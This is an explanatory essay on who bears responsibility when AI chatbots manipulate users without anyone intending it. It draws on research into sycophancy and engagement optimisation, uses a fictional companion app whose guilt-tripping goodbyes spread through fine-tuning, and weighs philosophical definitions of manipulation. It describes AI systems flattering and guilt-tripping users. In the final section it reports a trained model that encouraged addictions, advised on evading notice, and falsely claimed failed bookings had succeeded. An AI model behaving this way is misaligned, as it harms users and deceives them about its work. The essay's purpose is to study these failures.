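# Who is responsible when AI products manipulate people and nobody intended it

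## What does it mean for manipulation to arise without anyone designing it?

Unintended manipulation occurs when an AI product flatters, pressures or misleads people because doing so raises a number its makers track or train on, even though none of them intended that behaviour. The number might be how long people chat, or whether they open the app again the next day. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) trace much of the problem to incentives. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases the reward it receives during training. The behaviour may still not emerge if training is too short or there is too little data.

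Flattery is the best-known form of unintended manipulation. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because the model had become far too flattering and agreeable. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. Philosophers dispute whether anything can count as manipulation when nobody intended it. A working definition of manipulation can cover conduct that would plainly be manipulative if a person did it.

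### From developer to user

An AI product often involves two companies. The developer trains the underlying model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. The deployer offers a product built on that model and chooses how to measure the product's success. The user talks to the product and may know only the deployer's name. Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with invented characters, was a deployer of this kind in 2023. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company built its chatbot on GPT-J, a model that others had released. Meta both trains the Llama models and runs AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In a company like that, the developer and deployer are different teams, or the same team making different decisions.

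The cheapest way for a deployer to shape a model is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the model receives along with the conversation. Fine-tuning changes the numbers that make up the model, by continuing its training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Chai found that ordinary dialogue data made its chatbot dull to talk to, so it fine-tuned the chatbot on novels and other literature.

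Some models are also trained to produce outputs that earn a higher score, called a reward signal. People cannot score millions of replies by hand, so companies usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict the score. What the first model learns depends on what the score measures. In one of their schemes, Irvine and colleagues labelled a reply as engaging if the user then sent at least a set number of further messages, and in the simplest version one message was enough. The app then generated several replies and showed the user the one that scored highest. Such a label doesn't record why the user wrote back, so it treats a user who was amused the same as one who was apologising.

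An engagement metric is a measured quantity of use, such as session length or day-1 retention, the share of users who return the next day. Companies build reward signals out of engagement metrics, so the two are easy to confuse. A metric describes what many users did over days or weeks, but it does not show which sentence in which conversation affected their behavior. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), an account of how Meta trained its social characters, openly states the goal of increasing both the breadth and depth of engagement. The team could not train on those quantities directly, so they built stand-ins that score single replies. The main one predicted which of two replies human annotators would prefer. Others predicted what users would do, such as whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes.

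An A/B test completes the loop. The company gives different versions of the product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares their metrics. Nie and colleagues ran each of their tests for seven days, and seven of the eight models they deployed after the public launch raised engagement. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week test on Ash, a mental health chatbot, with about 6,700 users in each group. Day-1 retention rose by 2.15 percentage points.

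Such a test shows which version people came back to, but not why. To learn why, a company has to read conversations or measure something else as well. Zhu and colleagues did measure other things, and their simulations show why that is useful. When they picked the chatbot's replies solely for how likely the user was to agree, predicted retention rose 95% as much as it did under the balanced mix of 26 signals they eventually chose. The simulated users also wrote shorter messages and showed signs of distress less often. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as users disclosing less to a chatbot that had become sycophantic, rather than feeling better.

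### An invented companion app

Wren is a fictional chatbot app that plays the part of an attentive friend. The small company that runs it licenses the model from a large developer and uses a system prompt to instruct the chatbot to be warm and remember what users say. The company mainly watches the share of users who return each day, because its subscription income rises and falls with that share. Nobody there has ever asked for the chatbot to make users feel guilty, and if anyone had proposed it, the others would have refused.

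Every few weeks the company fine-tunes the model on past conversations, using only those where the user came back the next day. The model's goodbyes vary, and some are reproachful, because the developer trained it on human writing. Suppose 5% of Wren's goodbyes are reproachful ("Already? I suppose I'll just wait here"), and 46% of the users who get one return the next day, compared with 40% of the rest. Out of 10,000 goodbyes, 500 are reproachful, and 230 of those pass the filter, along with 3,800 of the others. Reproachful goodbyes now make up 5.7% of the training examples.

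If the model reproduces that share and later rounds work the same way, the odds of a reproachful goodbye grow by a factor of 0.46/0.40, or 1.15, each round. After twenty rounds, about 46% of Wren's goodbyes make the user feel bad for leaving. An A/B test of the latest version against the first would show the daily return rate up by about 2.5 percentage points. Most product teams would be pleased with that, and they wouldn't find out what caused the increase unless someone read the goodbyes.

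Goodbyes like these are common in real apps. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) said goodbye 200 times on each of the six most-downloaded companion apps, after a short chat. On five of them, an average of 37.4% of the replies used an emotional tactic, such as complaining that the user was leaving too soon or hinting at something the user would miss. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness-focused app called Flourish, produced none. De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 adults in a controlled chat. People sent an average of 0.23 further messages after a neutral farewell and 0.93 after "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!"

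This evidence supports the Wren story only in part. Anger explained the extra messages, as did curiosity when the chatbot held something back. Guilt did not, though the chats were brief and guilt may take longer to develop. The experiment also covered only the ten minutes after the goodbye, whereas Wren's owner counts users who return the next day. In another experiment, people who read the needy farewell were more likely than others to say they would stop using the app. The six-point advantage for reproach in the Wren story is therefore an assumption, and reproach might well make some users less likely to return.

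The audit also recorded what the apps produced without showing what caused them to produce it, a limit that matters more for questions of responsibility. De Freitas and colleagues take Flourish's clean record as evidence that design intent shapes an app's behaviour. They may be right, but a guilt-laden goodbye reads the same whether a manager ordered it, optimising for retention favoured it, or the model picked it up from fiction and nobody trained it out.

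### Manipulation that somebody did intend

If Wren's owner had written in the system prompt that the chatbot should make people feel guilty for leaving, this would be a familiar case of someone using a product to manipulate people on purpose. Companies built this kind of pressure into their products long before chatbots. It is known as a dark pattern, a design that impairs users' ability to make their own choices, usually to the company's benefit. One old example is the opt-out button for which someone wrote a label like "No, I like paying full price".

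*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes a family of dark patterns that exploit people's impulse to build and tend relationships, so that they act in the product's interest instead of their own. Some of these patterns have an identifiable designer. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) reports that in Replika, the user's companion appears in the background of the subscription screens and expresses pleasure when the user buys things for it. By contrast, nobody designed Wren's goodbyes, which became common because a filter kept letting them through.

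The case is also simpler when a user employs AI to manipulate someone else, such as a man who has a chatbot draft messages meant to frighten a former partner into replying. The intention is clearly the user's, and the remaining question about the companies is whether they should have blocked the request. Carroll and colleagues leave such uses aside because other researchers have studied them at length, and concentrate on manipulative behaviour that appears without explicit human intent.

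Manipulation that nobody intended can become deliberate if people learn about it and let it continue. If a support worker at Wren's company forwards forty complaints about clingy goodbyes, and the head of product looks at the retention chart and leaves the version running, the head of product has chosen to keep a behaviour that nobody designed. Calling manipulation unintended describes how it arose, but leaves open what people knew later and what they should have checked beforehand.

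### Four meanings of "responsible"

Two people can agree on every fact about Wren and still disagree about who is responsible, because "responsible" has several meanings. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts a scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to separate four of them: causing a harm, deserving blame for it, having a duty to prevent it, and being legally liable for it. In a case like Wren's, legal liability mostly means owing compensation.

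Causation is the easiest to establish. Porter and colleagues suggest counting something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together enough to produce the outcome. By that test, the causes of Wren's goodbyes include the developer's model, which could already produce reproach, and the deployer's decision to filter conversations by whether users returned daily. The chatbot is also a cause. An engineer can give it tasks, but on this account it cannot bear blame, duty or liability, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act differently.

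Blame also requires that the person could have acted differently and was in a position to foresee the result. To deserve resentment or punishment, the person must also have fallen short of a duty or of the care that people owe one another. The developer's engineers, who may never have heard of Wren, probably could not have foreseen its goodbyes. The data scientist who proposed the filter is harder to judge, because she could have picked another one, and whether she should have foreseen the guilt depends on what people in her field knew at the time. If nobody meets these conditions, no one is to blame for the harm, a situation philosophers call a responsibility gap.

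A duty, unlike blame, exists before anything has gone wrong. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) discusses an imaginary engineer whose recommendation algorithm becomes manipulative without his knowledge, and concludes that the companies behind such algorithms must take appropriate precautions before releasing them, whatever the engineer intended. Porter and colleagues hold that a duty should be clear, achievable and free of conflict with the holder's other tasks. If Wren's data scientist is paid a bonus for raising retention and must also watch for undue pressure on users, those two tasks conflict.

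A party can owe compensation without having done anything blameworthy. Employers sometimes have to pay for wrongs their employees commit, and *What's my role?* (2024) points out that a party can bear this vicarious responsibility without having contributed to the harm. Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product may owe damages even if nobody has shown that it was careless.

In one version of the Wren story, the four kinds of responsibility fall on different parties. The deployer's data team causes the goodbyes by fine-tuning the model, without foreseeing them. The developer has a duty under its licence to screen fine-tuned versions for emotional pressure, and it fulfils that duty with the best tests available, which miss the problem. The head of product reads the complaints and suppresses them, and so deserves the blame for the months that follow. A court later orders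 the company to refund a user who kept up her subscription for months because she could not bear to abandon Wren.

### "Provider" and "deployer" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act defines these roles differently from everyday usage. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online text of the Act's definitions, defines a "provider" as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and brings it to market or into service under their own name. Wren's owner fits that description even though it licensed its model. The Act also has a narrower term for it, "downstream provider", meaning a provider whose system integrates an AI model, whether its own or someone else's. The company that trained the model is also a provider, because the term covers models as well as systems.

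A "deployer" under the Act is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A care home that sets up Wren for its residents would be a deployer, but somebody who chats with Wren at home would not. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain "authority" as taking responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how it is used. Under the guidelines, one company can be both provider and deployer of the same system, so Wren's owner may be both.

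From here on, "developer" means the company that trains the underlying model, and "deployer" means the company that offers the product and sets its metrics, even where that company counts as a "provider" under the Act.

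## Can there be manipulation without an intention to manipulate?

Nobody at Wren's company meant to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye, so whether the reproachful goodbyes are manipulation depends on whether manipulation requires an intention and, if so, what that intention must be. The classic examples don't help much, because in them someone manipulates on purpose. In *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, an essay collection they edited in 2022, Jongepier and Klenk begin with Shakespeare's Iago, who plants a handkerchief to make Othello think his wife is unfaithful. When the plot comes out, everyone knows who manipulated Othello and roughly how to feel about it. People who learn that an algorithm has steered them are more often confused, or tired of such news.

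According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most definitions describe manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion. A guilt trip like Wren's could fit any of these descriptions. The harder disagreement is over what mental state a manipulator must have, or whether a manipulator needs a mind at all.

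### Accounts that require an intention

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it if they tried. Rational persuasion, by contrast, offers reasons openly, and coercion leaves a person only one acceptable option, usually in plain view. Lying can manipulate people, and so can playing on their guilt or desires without their noticing. The definition also covers some well-meant influence. A cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulating its customers, whereas a nutrition label is not, because it works openly and helps people think.

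Wren's goodbyes fit only part of this definition. A reproachful goodbye exploits loneliness and a readiness to feel guilty, which are the kinds of weakness the definition covers, but nobody targeted them. For Susser and colleagues, hidden exploitation makes an influence manipulative, and Wren's company neither planned the exploitation nor knew about it. The company did want users to come back, which might count as intending to influence them on a generous reading, but every shop wants the same of its customers. The goodbyes aren't clearly covert either, since a user who reads "Already? I suppose I'll just wait here" can recognise a guilt trip, even though she can't see the filter that made such messages common.

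This definition's requirement that manipulation be covert causes trouble even when no AI is involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are commonly considered manipulation, though they are usually obvious to their targets. Susser and colleagues suspect that these are mostly failed attempts to hide an influence. In their view, someone who often tempts others openly may deserve to be called manipulative, but strictly speaking manipulates them only when they are unaware of the influence. That reply assumes that someone tried to hide something, and nobody at Wren's company did.

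The philosopher Marcia Baron has a less demanding view. "Manipulative Machines", a chapter by Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson in Jongepier and Klenk's collection, discusses it. Baron holds that manipulation has a *mens rea*, the criminal law term for a guilty mind. The manipulator intends to get another person to do something and shows too little concern for that person as an agent in the process, but need not think of this as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues summarise the view as an intent to achieve an aim, along with recklessness about how. The philosopher Kate Manne adds that the motive may be unconscious. In her example, Joan sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. Manne judges that Joan manipulates them even though she has no conscious wish to make them feel guilty.

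Wren's company comes much closer to Baron's description. The head of product wants users to return the next day, which is an intention to get people to do something. The company left the choice of means to a filter and didn't read what came through. Whether that shows too little concern depends on how much checking a considerate person would have done, and people will disagree about the first few months. Leaving the version running after forty users have complained about clingy goodbyes is a much clearer case of too little concern. So on Baron's account, people can manipulate others by a method that none of them devised.

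Baron's account still doesn't fit this case perfectly. Baron has in mind one person trying to influence another, while Wren's head of product wants a percentage to rise and may never think about any particular user. The aim and the carelessness may also belong to different people. The head of product wants the returns, the data scientist chose the filter, and each might assume the other was watching for side effects. To apply the account, we have to find an employee who had both, or attribute a state of mind to the company as a whole.

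### Influence that is indifferent to reasons

Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, defines manipulation without requiring intention. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), he describes it as influence that is aimed at a goal and whose means were not chosen in order to reveal reasons to the target. The influence can't be accidental, but it only needs to have a function. A subscription that is hard to cancel has the function of keeping people subscribed, whatever its designers intended.

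According to the rest of the definition, a manipulator picks whatever works and lacks an honest adviser's aim of showing you why you should act. Klenk borrows an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a politician uses rational arguments only because she thinks they are the most promising way to win. On Klenk's view, she is manipulating the voters even if her arguments are good. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) had already compared manipulation to bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's technical sense. Unlike a liar, who intends to get a falsehood across, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true.

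According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Klenk's 2022 account of manipulation requires a certain mindset, a kind of negligence. His 2024 version need not require one, because a recommender system has a function even if it has no mind. This version is easy to apply to Wren, whose reproachful goodbyes became common because they brought users back, whether or not they gave anyone a reason to return.

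Klenk's definition also seems to cover Wren's friendly goodbyes, which would make them manipulative too. "Sleep well, and good luck with the interview" passed through the same filter as the reproachful goodbyes, and that filter recorded only whether the user returned. Most of the goodbyes that got through in the first round weren't reproachful. Klenk acknowledges the danger of classing generative AI systems as manipulative too broadly. As a first idea for making the view usable, he suggests comparing the means actually chosen with the means somebody would choose to reveal reasons.

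This comparison would help with Wren. Someone who wanted to show a user why she should return might mention that they had planned to rehearse interview questions the next day, and a friendly goodbye would be consistent with that aim. A complaint about waiting alone gives a false reason, since Wren does not wait for anyone. But the comparison would not identify Gorin's politician as manipulative, because her arguments could be exactly the ones an honest candidate would use. Under Klenk's definition, she is manipulative because of her reasons for choosing those arguments, which his proposed test does not examine.

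### Behaviour that exists because it works

Pepp and colleagues start from the effect on the person, drawing on two definitions that don't mention what the manipulator was thinking. Anne Barnhill defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that the person falls short of the ideals for such states, in ways typically not in the person's interest. A belief falls short if it is false, for instance, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Allen Wood describes manipulation as influence that circumvents or subverts rational decision-making. He accepts that there can be "manipulation without a manipulator", and gives the free market and the institution of advertising as examples.

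On their own, such definitions count too many things as manipulation. In one example, Daniel has recently left a destructive relationship built on heavy drinking. While shopping, he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner. He longs for their drunken evenings again and wants to buy alcohol to drink later. The stranger is only shopping, but has influenced Daniel's emotions and desires directly and against his interest, without giving him anything to reason about. This meets Barnhill's definition of manipulation.

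To exclude such cases, Pepp and colleagues add a necessary condition. When a behaviour or feature of X influences Y in a certain way, it is manipulation only if X has that behaviour or feature partly because it tends to influence Y, or others relevantly like Y, in that way. X can be a person, an animal, an institution or a machine. The condition is not sufficient, so it has to be combined with a definition like Barnhill's.

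The stranger is not manipulating Daniel, because the effect of his face on Daniel, or on people like Daniel, plays no part in explaining why he looks the way he does. His parents, his age and his barber might explain that. If a wine merchant had hired him because he looked like Daniel's former partner, the explanation would include his effect on Daniel, and somebody would also have intended the result.

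A further variation again leaves that person out. A shop's window screen rotates through hundreds of photographs, and software keeps the ones that sell the most wine. One picture, of a couple laughing over a bottle, stays up for months because it makes people who have given up drinking miss their old evenings. Nobody at the shop knows why it sells wine. The picture still meets the condition, since its effect on people like Daniel is part of why it stays in the window. Wren's goodbyes became common in the same way.

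In Wren's case, the filter kept reproachful goodbyes because users came back, and the story assumes they came back because they felt guilty. Pepp and colleagues explain Facebook's advertising algorithm similarly. It shows an advertisement because people are likely to click on it, and they are likely to click because of how the advertisement affects their attitudes. If Wren's users came back for some other reason, we would have to ask whether that reason also bypassed their judgement.

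Over twenty rounds of fine-tuning, the share of goodbyes that were reproachful rose from 5% to about 46%, so roughly nine in ten of the later reproaches are there because reproach brings people back. The same sentence could be a by-product of imitation in the first week and manipulation a year later, and nobody could tell which it was from a transcript.

It is unclear how far back the explanation may reach. People write guilt trips partly because guilt trips work, and a model that imitates human writing reproduces them. On a loose reading, that history is enough, so even the first 5% would meet the condition. A stricter reading, on which the effect must explain why this particular system behaves as it does, fits the chapter's examples better. Joan gives her gifts because of their effect on relatives like hers, and the Facebook algorithm picks advertisements because of their likely effect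 on its users.

### Novels, snacks and friendly chatbots

A thriller ends its chapters on cliffhangers because cliffhangers keep people reading, so it meets the explanatory condition. Carroll and colleagues mention a story that plays on emotions as something a broad definition might wrongly label harmful. If the thriller isn't manipulative, that is because its readers don't fall short of any ideal. They picked up the book in order to feel afraid for a fictional character. A reader who is still going at three in the morning before an exam is a harder case, since she would reject what she is doing if she thought about it clearly. Even so, few people would say that the book had manipulated her, perhaps because she knows what cliffhangers are for.

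Addictive food is a more awkward case. Suppose a snack company tries hundreds of recipes and keeps the one that people find hardest to stop eating. The recipe is on sale because of its effect, and the craving for a fifth handful is neither sensible nor in the eater's interest. The snack therefore seems to meet both Barnhill's definition and the explanatory condition, though it sounds odd to say that a crisp manipulates anyone. One could add that manipulation has to work through something the target takes to be meaningful, such as words or pictures, and not just through the body. Wren's goodbyes would meet that condition. Baron's account needs it too, because a snack maker who wants people to eat more and doesn't care how has both the aim and the recklessness that the account requires. So the oddity of calling crisps manipulative isn't a reason to prefer accounts that require intent.

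The case that matters most to companies is the chatbot that is warm because users like warmth, since many products fit that description. Its warmth, like Wren's reproach, persists because of its effect on users. Wood's version of the definition can distinguish the two by whether people would endorse their way of choosing if they considered it clearly and without error. Someone who comes back because she enjoys a friendly tone probably would, but probably not someone who has come to believe that the chatbot misses her and turns down dinner with friends to keep it company.

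The same warmth can therefore manipulate one user and not another, so no one can judge the product without knowing something about its users. Carroll and colleagues suggest that companies with recommender systems could find out by asking users how much time they want to spend on the service over the next month, and asking them afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. The company would have a conflict of interest over some of the answers, and some wishes may be wrong to respect.

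### What an AI system could intend

If no person intended the manipulation, the system may have. Carroll and colleagues identify four axes along which definitions of manipulation vary: intent, incentives, covertness and harm. A definition can require any combination of these, and each raises its own difficulties.

Incentives are the clearest of the four in Wren's case, because the filter favoured whatever brought users back. But they aren't strictly necessary, since a system with randomly set parameters could in principle behave manipulatively by chance. On one proposal about harm that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. A lonely user might be better off with Wren than without it, and better off still with a Wren that never reproached her, so whether Wren harms her depends on which alternative it is compared with.

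Of the axes, Carroll and colleagues come closest to treating covertness as essential. They argue that a person who knows about an influence has been persuaded if she assents to it and coerced if she doesn't. This leaves out the Wren user who recognises the guilt trip, resents it and opens the app the next day anyway. Nobody has coerced her, since she could delete the app without penalty. If she has been manipulated, then either manipulation can be open or the hidden part must be the filter.

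Carroll and colleagues define intent in software by what a system does. A system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about the system's moral status. They also describe more exact definitions by other researchers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hold, roughly, that a system intends an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and had no option with a higher expected value, judged by its own goals and model of the world. Under Ashton's most basic definition, which draws on criminal law, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

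Wren's chatbot has many other ways to say goodbye, but it seems to fail the rest of Ashton's test. It never observes whether the user opens the app the next day, and nothing in the story suggests that it predicts this when it writes a reproach. It was fine-tuned to imitate past conversations, so it is hard to identify a goal of its own that the user's return would advance. A differently built chatbot might pass the test. If the company showed the model how many users return, told it to increase that number and let it plan, the model might work out on its own that guilt is effective. It would then have intent in this functional sense, although no person had aimed to make users feel guilty.

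A test from Kenton and colleagues, which Carroll and colleagues also describe, gives a different result for the original Wren. Roughly, something counts as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. If reproach began to drive users away, the chatbot would carry on as before within any one conversation. Over several rounds of fine-tuning, though, reproachful goodbyes would become rarer because fewer of them would pass the filter. The adaptation comes from the whole cycle of filtering and retraining, which the company runs.

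Carroll and colleagues see problems with both including intent in a definition of manipulation and leaving it out. There is no agreed way to measure intent, but a definition without it might cover a system that tries random actions during training and once happens on one that is covert, harmful and rewarded. The condition that Pepp and colleagues propose excludes this first attempt without mentioning intent, since a random action doesn't happen because of its effect. If training then reinforces the action and the system repeats it, the effect partly explains the repetition.

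### Does a definition without intent cover too much?

The explanatory condition rules out accidents, such as the stranger who looks like Daniel's former partner, but not the many deliberate or well-tested influences that work on people's feelings and seem innocent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several, including dressing up for a job interview and showing smokers graphic pictures of the damage smoking does. People do these things because of their effect, so they meet the condition.

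The encyclopedia describes a dilemma for anyone who defines manipulation as bypassing reason. If "bypassing" means that the target doesn't deliberate at all, as in the popular picture of subliminal advertising, the definition excludes ordinary guilt trips. If it means any influence that isn't rational, the definition includes wearing a suit to an interview. Barnhill's definition avoids some of this problem. It doesn't count making a smoker afraid of lung cancer as manipulation, because the fear is fitting and serves the smoker's interests. But applying it requires deciding which emotions are fitting, and when a user's affection for a chatbot is excessive. People who disagree about that will disagree about which chatbots are manipulative, even if they accept the same definition.

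One response is to stop looking for a sharp boundary. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that manipulation is a cluster concept, whose instances resemble clear cases to a greater or lesser degree. Its features include exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, a lack of transparency, unwanted effects on the target and the intention to operate someone like a mechanism. Wren's goodbyes exploit vulnerabilities and have unwanted effects, and they arguably lack transparency, but the intention is missing. Cohen would place them somewhere on a continuum, but that wouldn't amount to a criticism, because he denies that manipulation is typically bad.

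Pepp and colleagues consider two other responses. One is that talk of manipulative machines might be a useful pretence, like a detective's remark that a crime scene "suggests" a struggle. People could speak this way to examine the harm and decide who should answer for it, without believing that software literally manipulates anyone. They favour the second, which the philosopher Sally Haslanger calls an ameliorative project. It starts from what a concept is for and looks for the version that serves those purposes best. If the purpose is to prevent harm, it makes sense to single out things whose features persist because they work, since those things will keep having the same effect. Chance influences are too many and too varied to be worth pursuing. Regulators would also not have to make legally binding guesses about people's states of mind.

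These are good reasons for a regulator to define manipulation without requiring intent, but they give less support to anyone who wants to condemn a company morally. In ordinary speech "manipulation" is usually a criticism, and much of its force comes from the thought of a schemer like Iago. People who drop intention from the definition to cover more cases can't assume that the same disapproval still applies. They need a separate argument that the company did something wrong, as Wren's company may well have done by never reading the goodbyes.

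Barnhill doubts that the definition of manipulation matters much for practical purposes. In her chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's collection, she proposes identifying the feature that leads people to call an influence manipulative, then asking whether influence with that feature is a problem. In Wren's case, the feature is the use of guilt to bring back people who had decided to leave. A company could agree to stop this without conceding that it was manipulative.

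### Who is the manipulator?

According to Susser and colleagues' account, there was no manipulator in Wren's early months, because nobody intended to exploit anyone. On Baron's account, the manipulators, if there were any, were particular people. Pepp and colleagues report that Baron finds it a stretch to say that the institution of advertising manipulates, and would rather say that individual advertisers or groups of them do. By the same reasoning, the manipulator at Wren's company would be the head of product who ignored the complaints, or a group of managers who wanted the returns and took no interest in how they came about.

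In his 2022 chapter, Klenk allows that people can be victims of manipulation without there being a manipulator. He separates what manipulators do from what has happened to their victims, and argues that a person's behaviour counts as manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. Othello's belief would have been manipulated even if Iago had been a robot. A Wren user who keeps returning out of guilt could therefore have a genuine complaint even if no person or machine counts as her manipulator. She would have to show that the goodbyes wronged her, which depends on what a company owes the people who use its product.

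"Manipulative Machines" allows that the system can be the manipulator, and a later post by the same authors for Cardiff University says outright that the manipulator is the algorithm itself. But the paper's condition applies to institutions too, and Wren's company also meets it. The company released its latest version because an A/B test showed that more users returned, and more users returned because the goodbyes made them feel guilty. The goodbyes' effect on users therefore partly explains the release, though nobody at the company knew about that effect. Anyone who accepts the condition and Barnhill's definition has as much reason to call the company a manipulator as to call the chatbot one. In another chapter of the same collection, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt treat manipulation that comes from maximising engagement as emergent, and compare it to collective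 action because it can't be traced to any one agent's intentions.

Identifying the manipulator doesn't settle who is to blame. Imagine two companies whose apps came to produce the same reproachful goodbyes in the same way. One had people read samples of conversations before every release, and they missed the pattern. The other received forty complaints and did nothing about them. The two chatbots are equivalent under the explanatory condition, yet the second company is far more to blame. Neither company could shift the blame to its chatbot, because a chatbot cannot bear blame. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point when introducing their definition of a system's intent, saying that they are "emphatically not absolving designers" of responsibility for safety.

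## How does training or selecting for engagement produce manipulative behaviour?

A company that wants a higher engagement metric can change its chatbot in three ways. It can train the model on signals from users, run A/B tests on finished versions and keep the one with the best numbers, or write a goal into the model's prompt. All three are routine product work, and each can produce a chatbot that manipulates people even though nobody at the company intended it. The experimental evidence is strongest for training, and A/B tests are bad at catching the manipulation that training produces.

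### Three routes, step by step

Training begins with a record of how users reacted. The company marks each reply or conversation as good or bad according to some signal, such as a thumbs-up or a return the next day, and adjusts the model to make replies like the good ones more likely. It then releases the adjusted model, and users' reactions to it become the next record. A behaviour that gets slightly more approval than its alternatives becomes a little more common in every round, which is how Wren's reproachful goodbyes went from 5% to about 46%.

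An A/B test can have the same result without any training on users' reactions. Engineers may have built the new version for an unrelated reason, such as to adopt a better model or shorten the prompt. If it also happens to be clingier, and clinginess brings people back, the company keeps it, and the next version has to beat it.

A deployer can add an instruction to the prompt, such as "keep the conversation going", but how the model carries it out depends on its earlier training. One model might respond with a question, and another with a sulky reply. Because somebody chose the goal in this case, the deployer comes closer to Baron's idea of a manipulator, who has an aim and is careless about the means.

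### When an objective contains an incentive to change the user

Researchers can look for a system's incentives before training it by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which an arrow from one item to another means that the first affects the second. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, uses a square for the system's decision and a diamond for the utility, the quantity the system is supposed to maximise. Other relevant facts about the world, such as a user's opinions, are "structure" nodes.

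*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) gives the example of a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, by changing users' opinions, which also affect what they click. The designers wanted the system to use only the direct effect, but it earns the same reward either way. If emotional users are easier to predict, for example, the system may get more clicks by showing posts that stir people up.

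Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. A diagram allows such an incentive for a variable exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through that variable, to the utility. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) describes this as the system needing both the ability to influence the variable and a motive to do so.

The formal definition compares the expected reward from the system's best decision with the expected reward if one variable took the value it would have had under some different decision, while everything else stayed the same. If the two differ under every optimal way of acting, the objective contains an incentive to control that variable.

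Suppose a Wren user has a 46% chance of returning after a reproachful goodbye. Suppose her chance would be 40% if she read the same words but felt only what she would have felt after a friendly goodbye. Her guilt then accounts for the six-point difference. An objective that counts returns therefore creates an incentive to make her feel guilty, even though it doesn't refer to guilt.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that drawing these diagrams requires knowing what causes what, and that the finished diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is. Carroll and colleagues add that the strength depends on how easily a system can influence people and how far ahead it is trained to plan. A recommender can't make anyone addicted with one video, but it might with a few hundred. *Causal Machine Learning* describes a simulation in which a recommender learned to act on such an incentive. It used its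 early recommendations to polarise simulated users, so that later recommendations catering to their new views would succeed more reliably.

As a remedy, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts the user would make if she still held her original opinions. The recommender then gains nothing by changing her opinions, because the prediction doesn't depend on the new ones. This works only if the model accurately describes the user as she was before any change, so they propose training it on posts offered one at a time.

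*Discovering Agents* (2022) notes that companies often train such predictors on past user data, which can bring the incentive back. If Wren's company trained a predictor on its old conversations, the predictor would score reproachful goodbyes highly, because past users came back after reading them. Chai's reward model, which predicted whether a user would write again, has the same weakness.

### Training a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

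Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the founding experiment on this problem in chatbots, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, to please simulated users. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only single replies marked good or bad, which is the kind of feedback a thumbs-up button supplies.

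In each round, the model talked with simulated users. Another language model, instructed to take the user's point of view, rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both groups, and began the next round with the updated model. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written about 128,000 openings for these conversations, covering four kinds of situation.

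In the first case, users told a therapy chatbot about a problem such as gambling or drinking and approved of replies that encouraged the habit. After training, the model gave that encouragement. When a pharmacist said she wanted to sell medication from her workplace to pay for lottery tickets, it called the plan clever and advised her on how to avoid being noticed. In the second case, users asked the model to book a flight or a restaurant table, and disliked being told that the booking tool had failed. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea.

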